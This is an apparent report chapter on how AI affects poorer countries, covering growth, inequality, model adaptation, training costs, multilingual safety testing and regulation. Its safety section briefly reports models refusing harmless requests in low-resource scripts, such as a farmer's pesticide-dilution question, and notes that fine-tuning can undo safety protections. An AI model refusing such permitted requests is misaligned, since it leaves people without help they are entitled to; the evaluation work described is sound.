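Inequality between countries also depends on who owns physical machines. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, a follow-up to Coefficient Giving's study, Proenca (2026) expects money to flow from poorer countries to richer ones, where AI makes investment more profitable. Interest rates in poorer countries would then rise relative to those in rich ones just when local firms needed loans to buy robots. He also thinks growth led by labour-intensive exports, the most successful route out of poverty since the Second World War, will probably stop working.

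### A lifeline and a divergence

The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a "lifeline" for developing economies, according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). The Bank thinks AI could help these countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), by contrast, warns that inequality between countries could start rising again after fifty years of convergence.

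The World Bank and the UNDP disagree less than it seems, partly because the World Bank compares poorer countries with their own past, while the UNDP compares them with rich countries. If AI raised growth from 3% to 5% in a poorer country and from 2% to 6% in a rich one, the poorer country would grow faster than before but stop catching up. Coefficient Giving's model has the same feature, since everyone in it eventually gains enormously.

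The World Bank's claim about a century of progress in a decade is also hard to believe if it refers to income. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes about seven times larger in a century. Doing that in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year, faster than in Coefficient Giving's most automated scenario. The claim makes more sense for particular services, such as Gill's examples of medical care, education, courts and advice to farmers. A district without a radiologist could plausibly get good X-ray readings within a few years instead of waiting for several generations of medical graduates.

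The World Bank and the UNDP differ more on what is likely to happen. The Bank's optimism depends on governments quickly closing gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. Someone who expects governments to close these gaps at their usual speed could accept all of the Bank's evidence and still share the UNDP's fear.

The World Bank also emphasizes the kinds of jobs that poorer countries have. Compared with rich countries, generative AI puts a much smaller share of their jobs at risk of automation, but could make workers more productive in nearly as large a share. This is reassuring about unemployment but less so about income, because firms also cut costs through automation. These figures also exclude jobs lost when foreign customers automate work they used to buy.

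Even the fifty years of convergence depend on whether one counts countries or people. Acemoglu and colleagues, who give every country equal weight, describe the distribution of income between countries since the 1950s as largely stable, with a small increase in its spread. If every person counts equally, the world looks much less unequal than it was, because China and India, which have over a third of the world's people, grew rapidly. If AI suits India better than it suits many small economies such as Chad, a new divergence could similarly look severe by the first measure and mild by the second.

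### Skilled and unskilled workers in the same country

Fabrizio Zilibotti, the economist who developed the skill-mismatch model with Acemoglu, finds that free access to technology designed for skilled workers raises inequality in the countries that import it. The earlier example shows why. Inventors in the rich country had developed 70 kinds of machine for skilled workers and 30 for unskilled workers, but only 15% of the poorer country's workers were skilled.

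Suppose the poorer country starts with all 30 kinds for unskilled workers but only 15 of the 70 for skilled workers. It then gets the other 55 for free. Finally, an AI system arrives that can do the work of 35 additional skilled workers.

| | Few skilled machines | All 100 machines | All machines plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 4,290 | 6,870 | 12,030 |
| Pay of an unskilled worker | 39 | 49 | 65 |
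| Pay of a skilled worker | 65 | 179 | 130 |
| Skilled pay ÷ unskilled pay | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Earnings of AI's owner | 0 | 0 | 4,540 |

Free access to the machines raises everyone's pay in the poorer country, but skilled workers gain far more because there are so few of them to use the machines. In the rich country, the same 100 machines give skilled and unskilled workers equal pay because inventors chose the mix of machines to suit its workforce. Imported technology can therefore make a poorer country more unequal even if it had no such effect where it was invented.

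When AI does skilled work itself, unskilled workers gain again, but skilled workers lose more than a quarter of their pay. Local workers as a group still earn about 9% more than before AI, but most of the extra output goes to the owner of the AI system. That money leaves the country if the owner is abroad and can charge the full value of the work, but it stays with local firms and their customers if competition forces the price down to the cost of computing.

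AI's effect on inequality within a country depends largely on whether it helps skilled workers or replaces them, and today it does some of both. People who speak English, own a computer and work in an office are the most likely to use it. In the Kenyan experiment, businesses that were already doing well may have gained while weaker ones lost. But AI that gave a community health worker some of a doctor's knowledge would make less-educated workers more valuable.

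Comparing the pay of skilled and unskilled employees leaves out much of the workforce. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a typical Latin American economy, where about half of workers are informal, meaning they work without a registered contract or social insurance. The model treats AI as imported capital, so changes in its world price affect the local economy, and informal work can absorb workers who lose formal jobs. A clerk in Lima who loses an office job to software may start selling food on the street instead of becoming unemployed. Unemployment figures would then hardly change, even though the clerk earned less and had lost a pension.

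### Call centres and outsourced office work

In poorer countries, AI competes most directly with call-centre and back-office workers. Their work consists mostly of language and routine decisions, and the clients are often foreign companies that can switch to AI when a contract ends.

At the Indian outsourcing firm mentioned earlier, AI was already taking over account searches and standard answers in about 2023. Live conversation is more expensive to automate. OpenAI's live voice model costs at least $3 an hour, which is far less than an American agent earns but more than some agents in poorer countries earn. A company cutting costs would therefore replace its American agents first.

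However, cheap labour protects jobs in poorer countries only while AI costs more, and the price of AI is falling quickly. Foreign customers also compare that price with the outsourcing firm's whole bill, which includes offices, managers and profit as well as wages.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Six takes on AI and global development*, declaring that growth led by service exports is dead. Tadepalli, a former development economist who now works on AI safety, gives this as his opinion, without employment figures. He also argues that the loss would be smaller than people think, because the success of India and, to a lesser extent, the Philippines never showed that other countries could do the same.

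Losing call-centre jobs could reduce inequality within a country while increasing inequality between countries. Call-centre workers are usually better educated and better paid than most people in their countries. If their pay fell, they would be closer to farm workers in income, but their country would be further behind its foreign customers. The drivers, cooks and shopkeepers who depend on their spending would also be harmed.

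The economist Dani Rodrik wants poorer countries to rely more on services that firms sell at home, such as transport and retail. Much of this work is physical, so AI threatens it less. But Tadepalli doubts that these services can support an economy without manufacturing, since trucking firms and shops need goods to carry and sell. If robots also take over factory work in rich countries, poorer countries may find it harder to build the industries that these services depend on.

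## Adapting existing AI or changing what gets invented

Mismatched AI would harm poorer countries less if people could adapt it after it arrived. The argument's fourth premise is that such adaptation closes only part of the gap. Besides adapting finished models to local conditions, people can change what researchers work on. The Green Revolution needed both, since Indian scientists could adapt high-yielding wheat to Indian pests only after researchers in Mexico had bred it.

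### How people adapt a finished model

The cheapest method leaves the model unchanged and supplies it with local documents. A programmer splits the documents into short passages, and software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software does the same with the question, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar, and sends them to the model along with the question. The Buenos Aires chatbot for official procedures works roughly like this. If a rule changes, the city only has to replace a document. But good documents are little help if the model can't understand the question, as may happen when the question is in Hausa.

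Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers collect examples of good answers, such as a few thousand farmers' questions with an agronomist's replies, and adjust the model's parameters until it tends to answer in the same way. Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of computing, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters and adds a small correction. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters,

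new W = W + B · A

Developers train only B, which is tall and narrow, and A, which is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain about 66,000, or 0.4% as many.

Fine-tuning works best for changing how a model behaves on a particular task. To teach a model a language or a region's history, developers usually need continued pretraining, which resumes the original training process with much more new text than fine-tuning uses.

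Training on a new language can also damage a model. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports attempts to improve the Georgian of a small Llama model from Meta. When the researchers adjusted every parameter, the model's score on school science questions in English fell from 70.9% to 9.0%, and its score on a Georgian reading test fell from 59.7% to zero. Guessing would earn about 25% on either test, so the model had apparently stopped giving usable answers. Low-rank adaptation avoided this damage, but neither it nor any of the other five training methods improved the average score on the Georgian tests. A larger model or more Georgian text might have produced better results.

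Developers can also compress a model so that it runs on cheaper equipment. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, though some people object that this appropriates the large model's abilities. They can also store each parameter less precisely, which usually loses some accuracy. Eight billion parameters take up 16 GB at two bytes each but 4 GB at half a byte each.

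Some adaptation changes only how people reach the model. With Ask Viamo Anything, a service described by the World Bank, people dial a local number on a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear a spoken answer from a large model in the cloud. They don't need to read or have internet access. In Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, new callers typically asked one question, while people who had used the service five to ten times had longer conversations on three to five topics. Callers may have come to trust the service more, or those who found it useless may have stopped calling.

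### Small AI and its limits

A model's size largely determines where it can run. The World Bank gives these rough figures:

| Parameters | Memory needed | Where the model runs | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 GB | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 GB | One server | Local network |
| More than 100 billion | More than 200 GB | Data centre | Constant internet |

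Some of the tools that the World Bank calls "small AI" use large models. Rori, the maths tutor tested in Ghana, runs on a large model in the cloud, but pupils need only a phone that can send messages.

Small models do best on narrow tasks. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves more accurately than government farm advisers do. Cough Against TB, developed in India, flagged nine out of ten people with tuberculosis from the sound of their coughs. That could help a clinic decide whom to test, though its value also depends on how many healthy people it flags. A small fine-tuned model detected hate speech on Nigerian Twitter better than a much larger one did.

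Small models fall furthest behind on complex or open-ended work. Suppose a small model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and a large one 99% of the time. The difference hardly matters on a single step, but on a task with 20 steps, the small model finishes without a mistake 36% of the time and the large one 82%. But small models are improving quickly. Matching the first version of ChatGPT took 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024.

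An organisation that runs its own model pays no fee for each use, but it has to use the model heavily to recover the cost of running it. Suppose a server and the person who maintains it cost $20,000 a year. At the prices in the earlier invoice example, a firm would have to process about 560,000 pages a year to spend less than it would on a frontier model, and about 44 million to spend less than it would on OpenAI's small one. Most firms would need a different reason to run their own model, such as keeping patients' records in the country or working without an internet connection.

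### Latam-GPT and Sarvam

The World Bank recommends that countries first adopt AI tools as they are, then adapt them, and only later, if they have the resources, try to advance AI themselves. Adoption is quick because the seller provides most of what the tool needs, but the tool may not suit local conditions. One AI medical assistant in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it followed the practices of rich-country hospitals. Adaptation takes local data, engineers and computing power. The World Bank thinks only a few countries can afford to advance AI, which it says includes training a language model from scratch.

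Latam-GPT is an adapted model meant to counter linguistic biases and cultural limitations in existing models (Linna, 2026, *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*). Sarvam AI, an Indian company, instead trained its models from scratch with government help.

| | Latam-GPT | Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters | None |
| Training | 300 billion more tokens, in Spanish, Portuguese and English | Entirely new models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters |
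| Organisers | Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and about 60 institutions in 15 countries | One company, chosen by the Indian government |
| Help with computing | $250,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud | Over 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months |

By starting from Llama, the Latin American team benefited from training that Meta had already paid for. It also came to depend on Meta for the model and on Microsoft for the computers that run it. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) adds that the agreement with Microsoft doesn't specify the terms on which others may modify or reuse Latam-GPT.

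General models have improved a great deal since Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, and a regional model has to improve on the newer ones to be worth the effort. PatagonIA, another regional model, specialises in Chilean Spanish. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), it did no better on questions about Latin American culture than medium-sized general models such as GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.5 on the Latin American questions in Spanish and 88.0 on similar questions about Spain. The questions about Spain may have been easier, or the model may contain less information about Latin America.

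Training a model from scratch lets a company choose its own tokenizer and mix of training data, which are hard to change later. But it doesn't create new text in languages that have little of it.

### What a national model costs

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimate what Brazil or Mexico would pay to train a model good enough for schools, legal work and public administration, though not a frontier model. They assume about as much computing as DeepSeek used for its 671-billion-parameter model, and calculate

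chips needed = total operations ÷ (training time in seconds × a chip's peak operations per second × 0.552)

where 0.552 is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. With Nvidia's H100 chips, the model costs $8–14 million. With older A100 chips, it costs $19–32 million, because an A100 costs about a third as much as an H100 but does less than a sixth of the work. Training for 150 days instead of 90 cuts the number of chips by 40%, so a patient government can spend less. Electricity makes up less than 5% of the total.

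These estimates are probably too low. They cover equipment and electricity but not engineers, data or failed experiments. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on a variant of the H100, almost four times what the formula gives. At that rate, the cheaper option would cost roughly $30–50 million. India also gave Sarvam more than ten times as many chips as the H100 plan requires.

Brazil or Mexico could afford even $50 million, but would have to spend it again whenever the model became outdated. A small country would pay just as much from a far smaller budget, unless it shared the cost. If 15 countries split $50 million equally, each would pay about $3.3 million.

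Cheap electricity doesn't help much either. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) compares 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12–20%, because most of that cost is hardware, which sells at world prices. A country without cheap power therefore loses little by renting computers abroad.

For many governments, the bigger problem is the budget. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that high public debt leaves little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure their full cost poorly. Grigorian thinks countries can still adopt AI if governments make it easier for businesses to use it productively. Sirimanne and Tesfachew, in *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, also favour using existing frontier models, and note that wages and debt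 service account for up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies.

### Fewer open models to adapt

Fine-tuning for a language or continued pretraining usually starts from an open-weight model. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that are open fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. Companies tend to publish a model when they expect to earn more from related products than they lose in sales of the model itself, and those expectations can change. Meta has paused work on Behemoth, its most powerful open model, and released a newer model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. The Latam-GPT team may therefore have to start from a model made by a company other than Meta next time.

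The falling share matters less than the gap between the best open and closed models, because a country needs only one good open model to adapt, and models that are already open stay open. If the gap grew to several years, people would often have to choose between a model that fits local conditions and a much more capable one. The text that Latin American institutions collected would still be useful, since they could train any later open model on it.

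### Making neglected users worth serving

The World Bank warns that a tool for people with low incomes may never recover its cost, even if it is cheap to run. Governments and donors can change that by lowering the cost of serving these users, paying more for products that serve them, or funding the research themselves.

Shared datasets lower the cost. Most African languages have less than ten hours of recorded speech that developers clearly have the legal right to use. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and a national research network signed 15 agreements with broadcasters, publishers and government agencies. These expanded the supply of good recordings in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. A preliminary estimate puts the cost at less than $10 an hour, implying a total of about $100,000, a small fraction of the price of a national model. For now, only researchers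 can use the recordings, and only non-commercially, although the partnership plans to sell subscriptions to companies. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has produced open datasets in dozens of languages. Many such projects rely on volunteers and short-term funding.

A purchase commitment increases the reward. Donors promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist if it meets a specification, as they have done with vaccines. They might offer $3 per farmer per season, for up to ten million farmers, for a Hausa voice service that raises harvests in a randomised trial. The developer could then earn up to $30 million a season by serving people who can't pay much themselves. Paying for better harvests instead of test scores would also discourage developers from tuning a model to pass a test.

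Such commitments are awkward to apply to AI because it improves so quickly. If the next general model would have met the specification anyway, donors would be paying for something they would have got without the commitment. Commitments therefore make most sense for products that general progress in AI is unlikely to produce soon.

Governments are also large customers. Ohlenburg and Chia (2026), in *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, put public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries at 13% of GDP, or about $5.4 trillion a year, though AI is still a small part of it. The World Bank suggests that governments reward tools for working offline and keeping data in the country, instead of buying whichever model ranks highest. Such rules, if badly written, could favour a weak local product over a better foreign one.

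Public research can help where companies might not respond even to a generous buyer. The foundations behind the Green Revolution paid for crop research that seed companies had little reason to do. Acemoglu wants poorer countries to take a leading role in AI research, as they did in that crop research, and to argue their case through bodies such as the United Nations.

### Lessons from renewable energy

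Acemoglu's main example of successful redirection is renewable energy. Governments subsidised clean power, customers and employees concerned about the climate put pressure on companies, and investment then moved towards renewables. He acknowledges that the subsidies relied on a way of measuring the problem, and that no complete equivalent yet exists for excessive automation. It is much harder to measure how much of a chatbot's design is inappropriate for Kenya than to measure a power station's emissions.

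The comparison with climate change is also weaker politically. People in rich countries had their own reasons to worry about the climate, but bad AI advice on a Kenyan farm does them no obvious harm, so they have less reason to demand that companies fix it.

Verhoogen agrees with Acemoglu that frontier technology suits rich countries best, but doubts that governments can do much to redirect it, partly because labour-intensive techniques can make firms less productive. The firms most exposed to Brazil's tax on foreign technology shrank, paid lower average wages and became less likely to export.

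His other reason is that an invention is rarely finished in one step. Competing firms make many small improvements, each building on earlier ones, and some lines of research lead nowhere. In fuel cells, for example, one line of electrode patents reached a dead end before 1980, and later work continued from a different branch. Verhoogen doubts that public funding can usually sustain such a long process. He makes exceptions for farming and vaccines, but thinks repeating those successes would take huge amounts of money and political effort. Without both, governments might push their industries into a dead end or a technology that always lags behind the frontier.

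He would rather support activities in which firms learn skills that spread to others, even if those activities employ few unskilled workers. His example is the Chinese company Midea, which began by making bottle lids in 1968. It moved on to fans and air conditioners, worked with Toshiba, and tried to reach the technology frontier in each new product as quickly as possible. By 2021 it was the world's largest maker of household appliances, with about 150,000 employees.

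Renewable energy is a partial answer to Verhoogen's objection. Subsidies created a market for competing firms, which could then make the small improvements themselves. Purchase commitments and shared datasets could work similarly for AI, without a public laboratory having to plan every step.

His objection also applies less to adapted AI than to labour-intensive machinery. A team that adapts an open model can move its data and tests to a better model when one appears, so it keeps benefiting from progress at the frontier, whereas a company that trains its own model from scratch has to keep up by itself. The best argument for Sarvam may be that its engineers learn skills they couldn't get by using somebody else's model, which is like the argument Verhoogen makes for Midea. India would lose some of that benefit if those engineers emigrated, and it already has the largest net loss of leading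 AI researchers among the countries the World Bank lists.

### Which mismatches adaptation can remove

Adaptation works best when a model already has the necessary ability and lacks only local information. If that information exists only in people's heads or speech, somebody has to record it first. If nobody has found a good way to do the task, it needs new research.

| Mismatch | Possible remedy | Is adaptation enough? |
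|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know local laws or prices | Local documents | Usually, if the documents exist and are up to date |
| Users have basic phones or can't read | Voice calls, or texts for people who can read | Usually, if the model handles their language well |
| Patients differ from those in the training data | Adjustment or retraining with local records | Often, once someone has collected the records |
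| The language has little digital text | New recordings and text, then more training | Partly, and results so far are mixed |
| Users can't tell good advice from bad | Tools that do the whole task or offer fewer choices | Rarely, because such tools need new designs and trials |
| The tool mainly saves cheap labour | Lower prices, or tools that do something more valuable | No, because an hour saved is still worth little |
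| The work is physical, such as weeding a small farm | Cheaper, tougher machines | No |

The fourth premise is therefore weaker for AI than it was for crops, at least where a model lacks only local information. For languages, it is harder to judge because researchers have rarely tested an adapted model against the newest general one on the same local task. The Georgian and Chilean results suggest that adapting a model well is harder than the low price of fine-tuning implies.

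The premise is strongest for the last three rows. Translating an office assistant into Swahili doesn't make it worth much to a firm that pays its clerks $1.50 an hour. A tool that prevented crop losses could be worth far more, because its value would depend on the harvest instead of the wage. Local data and an existing model may be enough to build such a tool for some crops, but for others somebody will first have to discover how to prevent the loss.

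## Whether AI safety standards suit poorer countries

A team that adapts a model to local conditions can accidentally make it less safe. The World Bank warns that fine-tuning can undo a developer's protections against harmful answers. The team therefore has to test the model again, but most safety tests are in English. Other safety standards can also suit poorer countries badly. An AI company's terms may require a licensed professional in places that have very few, and a law has little effect if the regulator can't afford to enforce it.

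### Safety tests outside English

To test a model's safety, researchers usually send it harmful requests and count how often it responds acceptably, for example by refusing. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test by government bodies from Singapore, Kenya and elsewhere. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, with prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, and people judged the answers. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but none were more than about 10–15% below it. On privacy, results were worse in English than in the other languages.

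That gap is fairly small, but none of the ten languages has as little digital text as Wolof. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, so the choice of model can matter more than the language.

Testing in a new language also takes more than translating the prompts, partly because laws differ between countries. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is no longer under copyright in Canada, where the Cantonese answers were judged. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that literal translations leave out local metaphors and coded language. Testers can't save money by having another AI model do all the grading, either. The AI judge disagreed with people on 15.0% of the answers in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese, often because it accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

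*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12, this is a demanding measure, because a model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language would score about 12%. Some models also refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts. Such refusals can do harm, for instance if a farmer asks how to dilute a pesticide safely and gets no answer.

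### Harmless questions with dangerous answers

*AfriGuard* (2026), a paper on safety in African languages, calls refusal an incomplete measure. Measuring refusals can't detect a wrong answer to a question the model should answer. To look for such answers, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same 12 medical questions in English and Hausa in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. Stopping early can make the disease resistant to drugs.

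Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models that run on local computers | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The small models gave harmful answers 5% of the time in English. In Hausa the figure was 25% or 38%, depending on how the researchers classed evasive and unintelligible answers. Two of the small models had extra medical training, which didn't help in Hausa. The study is small, and the frontier model's scores rest on especially few answers because some requests failed. But the difference is large, and a clinic without reliable internet can run only small models, so testing a frontier model in English doesn't show how safe that clinic's model will be.

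Local tests don't need to be very large. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases written in Kenya. Physicians rated the answers for safety and for how well they suited local conditions, without knowing which came from AI.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 real conversations about health, donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated about one in five of them high-risk. When the judge was also given what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share rose by 13–17 percentage points. A test made up of single questions would miss those extra cases. The study included no users from rich countries, so it can't show that ChatGPT's advice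 is less safe in poorer ones.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list failing to refer users to a professional as a recurring fault. That failure is serious if a child is too ill to drink, but "see a doctor" is poor advice for a mild rash when the nearest doctor is a day's journey away.

### Rules that need a licensed professional

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid people to build tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review medical or legal advice before it reaches an individual. The reviewer needs a licence only where the law requires one, so the rule can suit countries where nurses or clinical officers treat most patients.

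If 10,000 people each ask a medical chatbot one question a month and a doctor spends two minutes reviewing each answer, the reviews take about 333 hours a month. Kenya has two doctors per 10,000 people. If doctors work 160 hours a month, the reviews would take slightly more than all the time those two have. The United States has 37 doctors per 10,000 people, and the reviews would take less than 6% of their time.

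Both rules concern advice that one person or organisation offers to another. A mother in Kisumu can therefore ask ChatGPT about her baby's fever without any review, while a charity that builds a Swahili chatbot around Kenyan guidelines needs a professional to review its advice. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners. Tools such as AI Consult, the assistant used in Nairobi clinics, fit the rules more easily because a clinician sees the advice first.

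### One chatbot in two places

The numbers in this example are invented. A medical chatbot makes a harmful mistake in 10% of cases and a doctor in 5%. Without any care, 30% of cases go wrong.

| What users would do without the chatbot | Cases that go wrong without it, per 1,000 | Cases that go wrong with it, per 1,000 | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All see a doctor | 50 | 100 | 50 more |
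| Half see a doctor, half get no care | 175 | 100 | 75 fewer |
| All get no care | 300 | 100 | 200 fewer |

The same tool is harmful in the first place and beneficial in the last. If s is the share of users who would otherwise have seen a doctor, the chatbot does good on balance when

0.10 < 0.05 · s + 0.30 · (1 − s)

which is true whenever s is below 80%. A rule that AI must be as accurate as a doctor would ban the chatbot everywhere, at a cost of 200 cases per 1,000 where there is no care. A rule that it must only be better than nothing would allow it everywhere, including where it drives patients away from doctors.

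The real numbers are hard to find in practice. In the randomised trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but the tool's users were clinicians. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports that older models identified the right conditions in 94.9% of test cases by themselves, while members of the public who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. The 10% in the example therefore has to include mistakes caused by users' misunderstandings and be measured in the language they speak. A chatbot that made harmful mistakes in 38% of cases would be worse than no care.

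Something similar happened with RotaShield, a vaccine that protects infants against rotavirus, which American regulators licensed in 1998. It caused a dangerous bowel blockage in about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants, according to *Childhood Intussusception*, a literature review. The United States stopped recommending it within months, which led to its withdrawal worldwide, as *A benefit–risk analysis of rotavirus vaccination, France, 2015* notes. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the withdrawal prudent in the United States, where rotavirus killed 20–60 people a year, but argues that not testing and using the vaccine further in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths over the following decade.

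The strict standard also had a benefit. Manufacturers tested each of the next two vaccines on more than 60,000 infants, and later studies put the risk of a blockage at no more than one or two in 100,000. The delay might be much shorter for AI, since developers release better models every few months. That strengthens the case for waiting when a better tool is nearly ready.

### Whether a lower bar is a double standard

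*Ethical challenges in mass drug administration for reducing childhood mortality* reports on interviews about giving antibiotics to whole communities, which can save children's lives in places with high child mortality.

The study's interviewees disagreed about whether this was a double standard. One bioethicist said nobody would recommend it in New York, mainly because New York has alternatives. A funder objected that poverty is what really kills these children, and that no pill can treat it.

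Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, hold that people in rich and poor countries are owed the same standard of health. They also accept that wider access can justify some loss of accuracy, but warn that poor care can be worse than none. A shared standard is compatible with accepting less accuracy if the standard is a goal and the chatbot is a step towards it. Every country can apply the same rule, that a tool must do better than what its users would otherwise get, even though this rule permits the chatbot in only some countries.

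The rule is open to abuse, because somebody has to decide what users would otherwise get. If a company could supply a version that errs in 6% of cases at the same cost, selling poorer countries one that errs in 10% would be a real double standard. A government might also use the chatbot as an excuse not to train nurses. The fair comparison is with the best care the country could realistically provide, and regulators would have to repeat the comparison as that care improves.

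The example counts mistakes but leaves out who is liable for them. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how AI companies use their terms to shift liability to users. Where courts are also slow or expensive, a company has less reason to fix its mistakes. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, on liability for AI misdiagnosis, argues against simply exporting rich countries' rules, because the cost could keep useful tools away from places short of doctors. But it warns that developers may release risky tools wherever oversight is weakest. Björkegren sees an opportunity for governments to write new rules for AI instead of extending rules designed for human professionals.

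Local comparisons also fail when the risk falls on people who don't benefit. If a model helps someone to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, the victims may live in another country, so one country's need for cheap advice can't justify a weak safeguard. Countries need a common minimum standard for such dangers. Poorer countries would benefit from one too, since the World Bank expects cyberattacks to spread quickly where security is already weak. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes different views of safety thresholds as an obstacle to common rules, with rich countries more concerned about security and poorer ones about access. But countries could agree on limits for dangers that cross borders and still set their own thresholds for a medical chatbot.

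A focus on catastrophe can leave everyday systems unexamined. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that governments designed their AI safety institutes to test frontier models, and that systems which allocate welfare, health care and farm credit in poorer countries escape scrutiny. The institutes' multilingual test covered privacy and ordinary crime, but not decisions like these. Testing a chatbot's refusals would not have found an error that the World Bank describes, in which a government's AI system denied a 67-year-old widow subsidised grain because it confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner.

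### Starting from existing law

The World Bank advises countries with little regulatory capacity to start with their existing laws, find the gaps, and use voluntary international standards to teach firms and public agencies good practice. Organisations have published or begun more than 800 such standards, on topics such as assessing an AI system's likely effects.

Existing laws already work in some cases. In 2023 Senegal's data protection authority stopped a company from monitoring its employees with facial recognition, and its Kenyan counterpart suspended Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises. In January 2026 the Philippines used a cybercrime law to block the chatbot Grok over sexual images made without consent. It lifted the ban five days later, after Grok's developer added safeguards.

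There is also little evidence about comprehensive AI laws. The European Union has postponed most of its own rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Such laws also need adequately funded regulators. In low-income countries, 43% of data protection authorities strongly disagree that their budgets are adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Critics cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) object to copying European rules where enforcement is weaker and social norms and economies differ.

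The World Bank does not think voluntary standards are enough, because companies can adopt them on paper without changing what they do. It wants governments to make the most important standards binding where rights or safety are at stake, and to have safeguards in place before harm spreads. It fears that one large disaster could destroy public trust and slow AI adoption for years. In the chatbot example, though, waiting for safeguards also harms people.

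Many poorer countries have already adopted voluntary AI rules. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), 78% of the policy areas that AI frameworks cover in the Global South have only non-binding rules, compared with 42% in the Global North. For these countries, the harder part of the World Bank's advice is paying for enforcement.

Voluntary standards, like machines, can also reflect the conditions in which they were developed. The World Bank acknowledges that the people who write standards, often a small group of technical experts and companies, have to decide what counts as fair or safe. A standard that calls for detailed records and outside auditors might suit a bank but not a start-up with four employees. A chatbot could also meet a standard by passing tests in English and still give dangerous answers in Hausa.

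A standard based on local results would avoid some of this. The World Bank recommends testing models on local data before deployment and not deploying those that fail. A health ministry could require a developer to report results on a few hundred local cases, in the languages patients speak, alongside the results of those patients' current care. That would still take clinicians' time, but far less than reviewing every answer.

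## Which countries gain influence over AI norms

The argument's fifth premise is that when developers design AI for certain countries, those countries gain influence over the norms that govern it, while other countries lose out. For example, a health ministry can enforce a rule requiring local test results only if the developer wants to stay in the country. If the market is too small to matter to the developer, it can leave or ignore the rule.

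A country has influence if companies or other governments act differently because of what it wants. A government gains no influence by signing a declaration it did nothing to shape, and a country doesn't gain any just because many of its people use AI.

### Behaviour that developers write into models

Developers have the most direct influence. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, including when to refuse a request and how to treat disputed political questions. During training, people or other models grade answers against principles like these, and highly graded answers become more likely. The same behaviour then reaches users everywhere, so a decision in San Francisco about how frankly to discuss religion affects people in Manila and Nairobi, whose governments had no part in it.

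In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) calls AI constitutions the point of highest leverage in alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend. Frazier adds that American laws regulating their contents would face an obstacle in the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Other governments don't face that obstacle, but they need some way to pressure the AI company, such as control of a market it wants.

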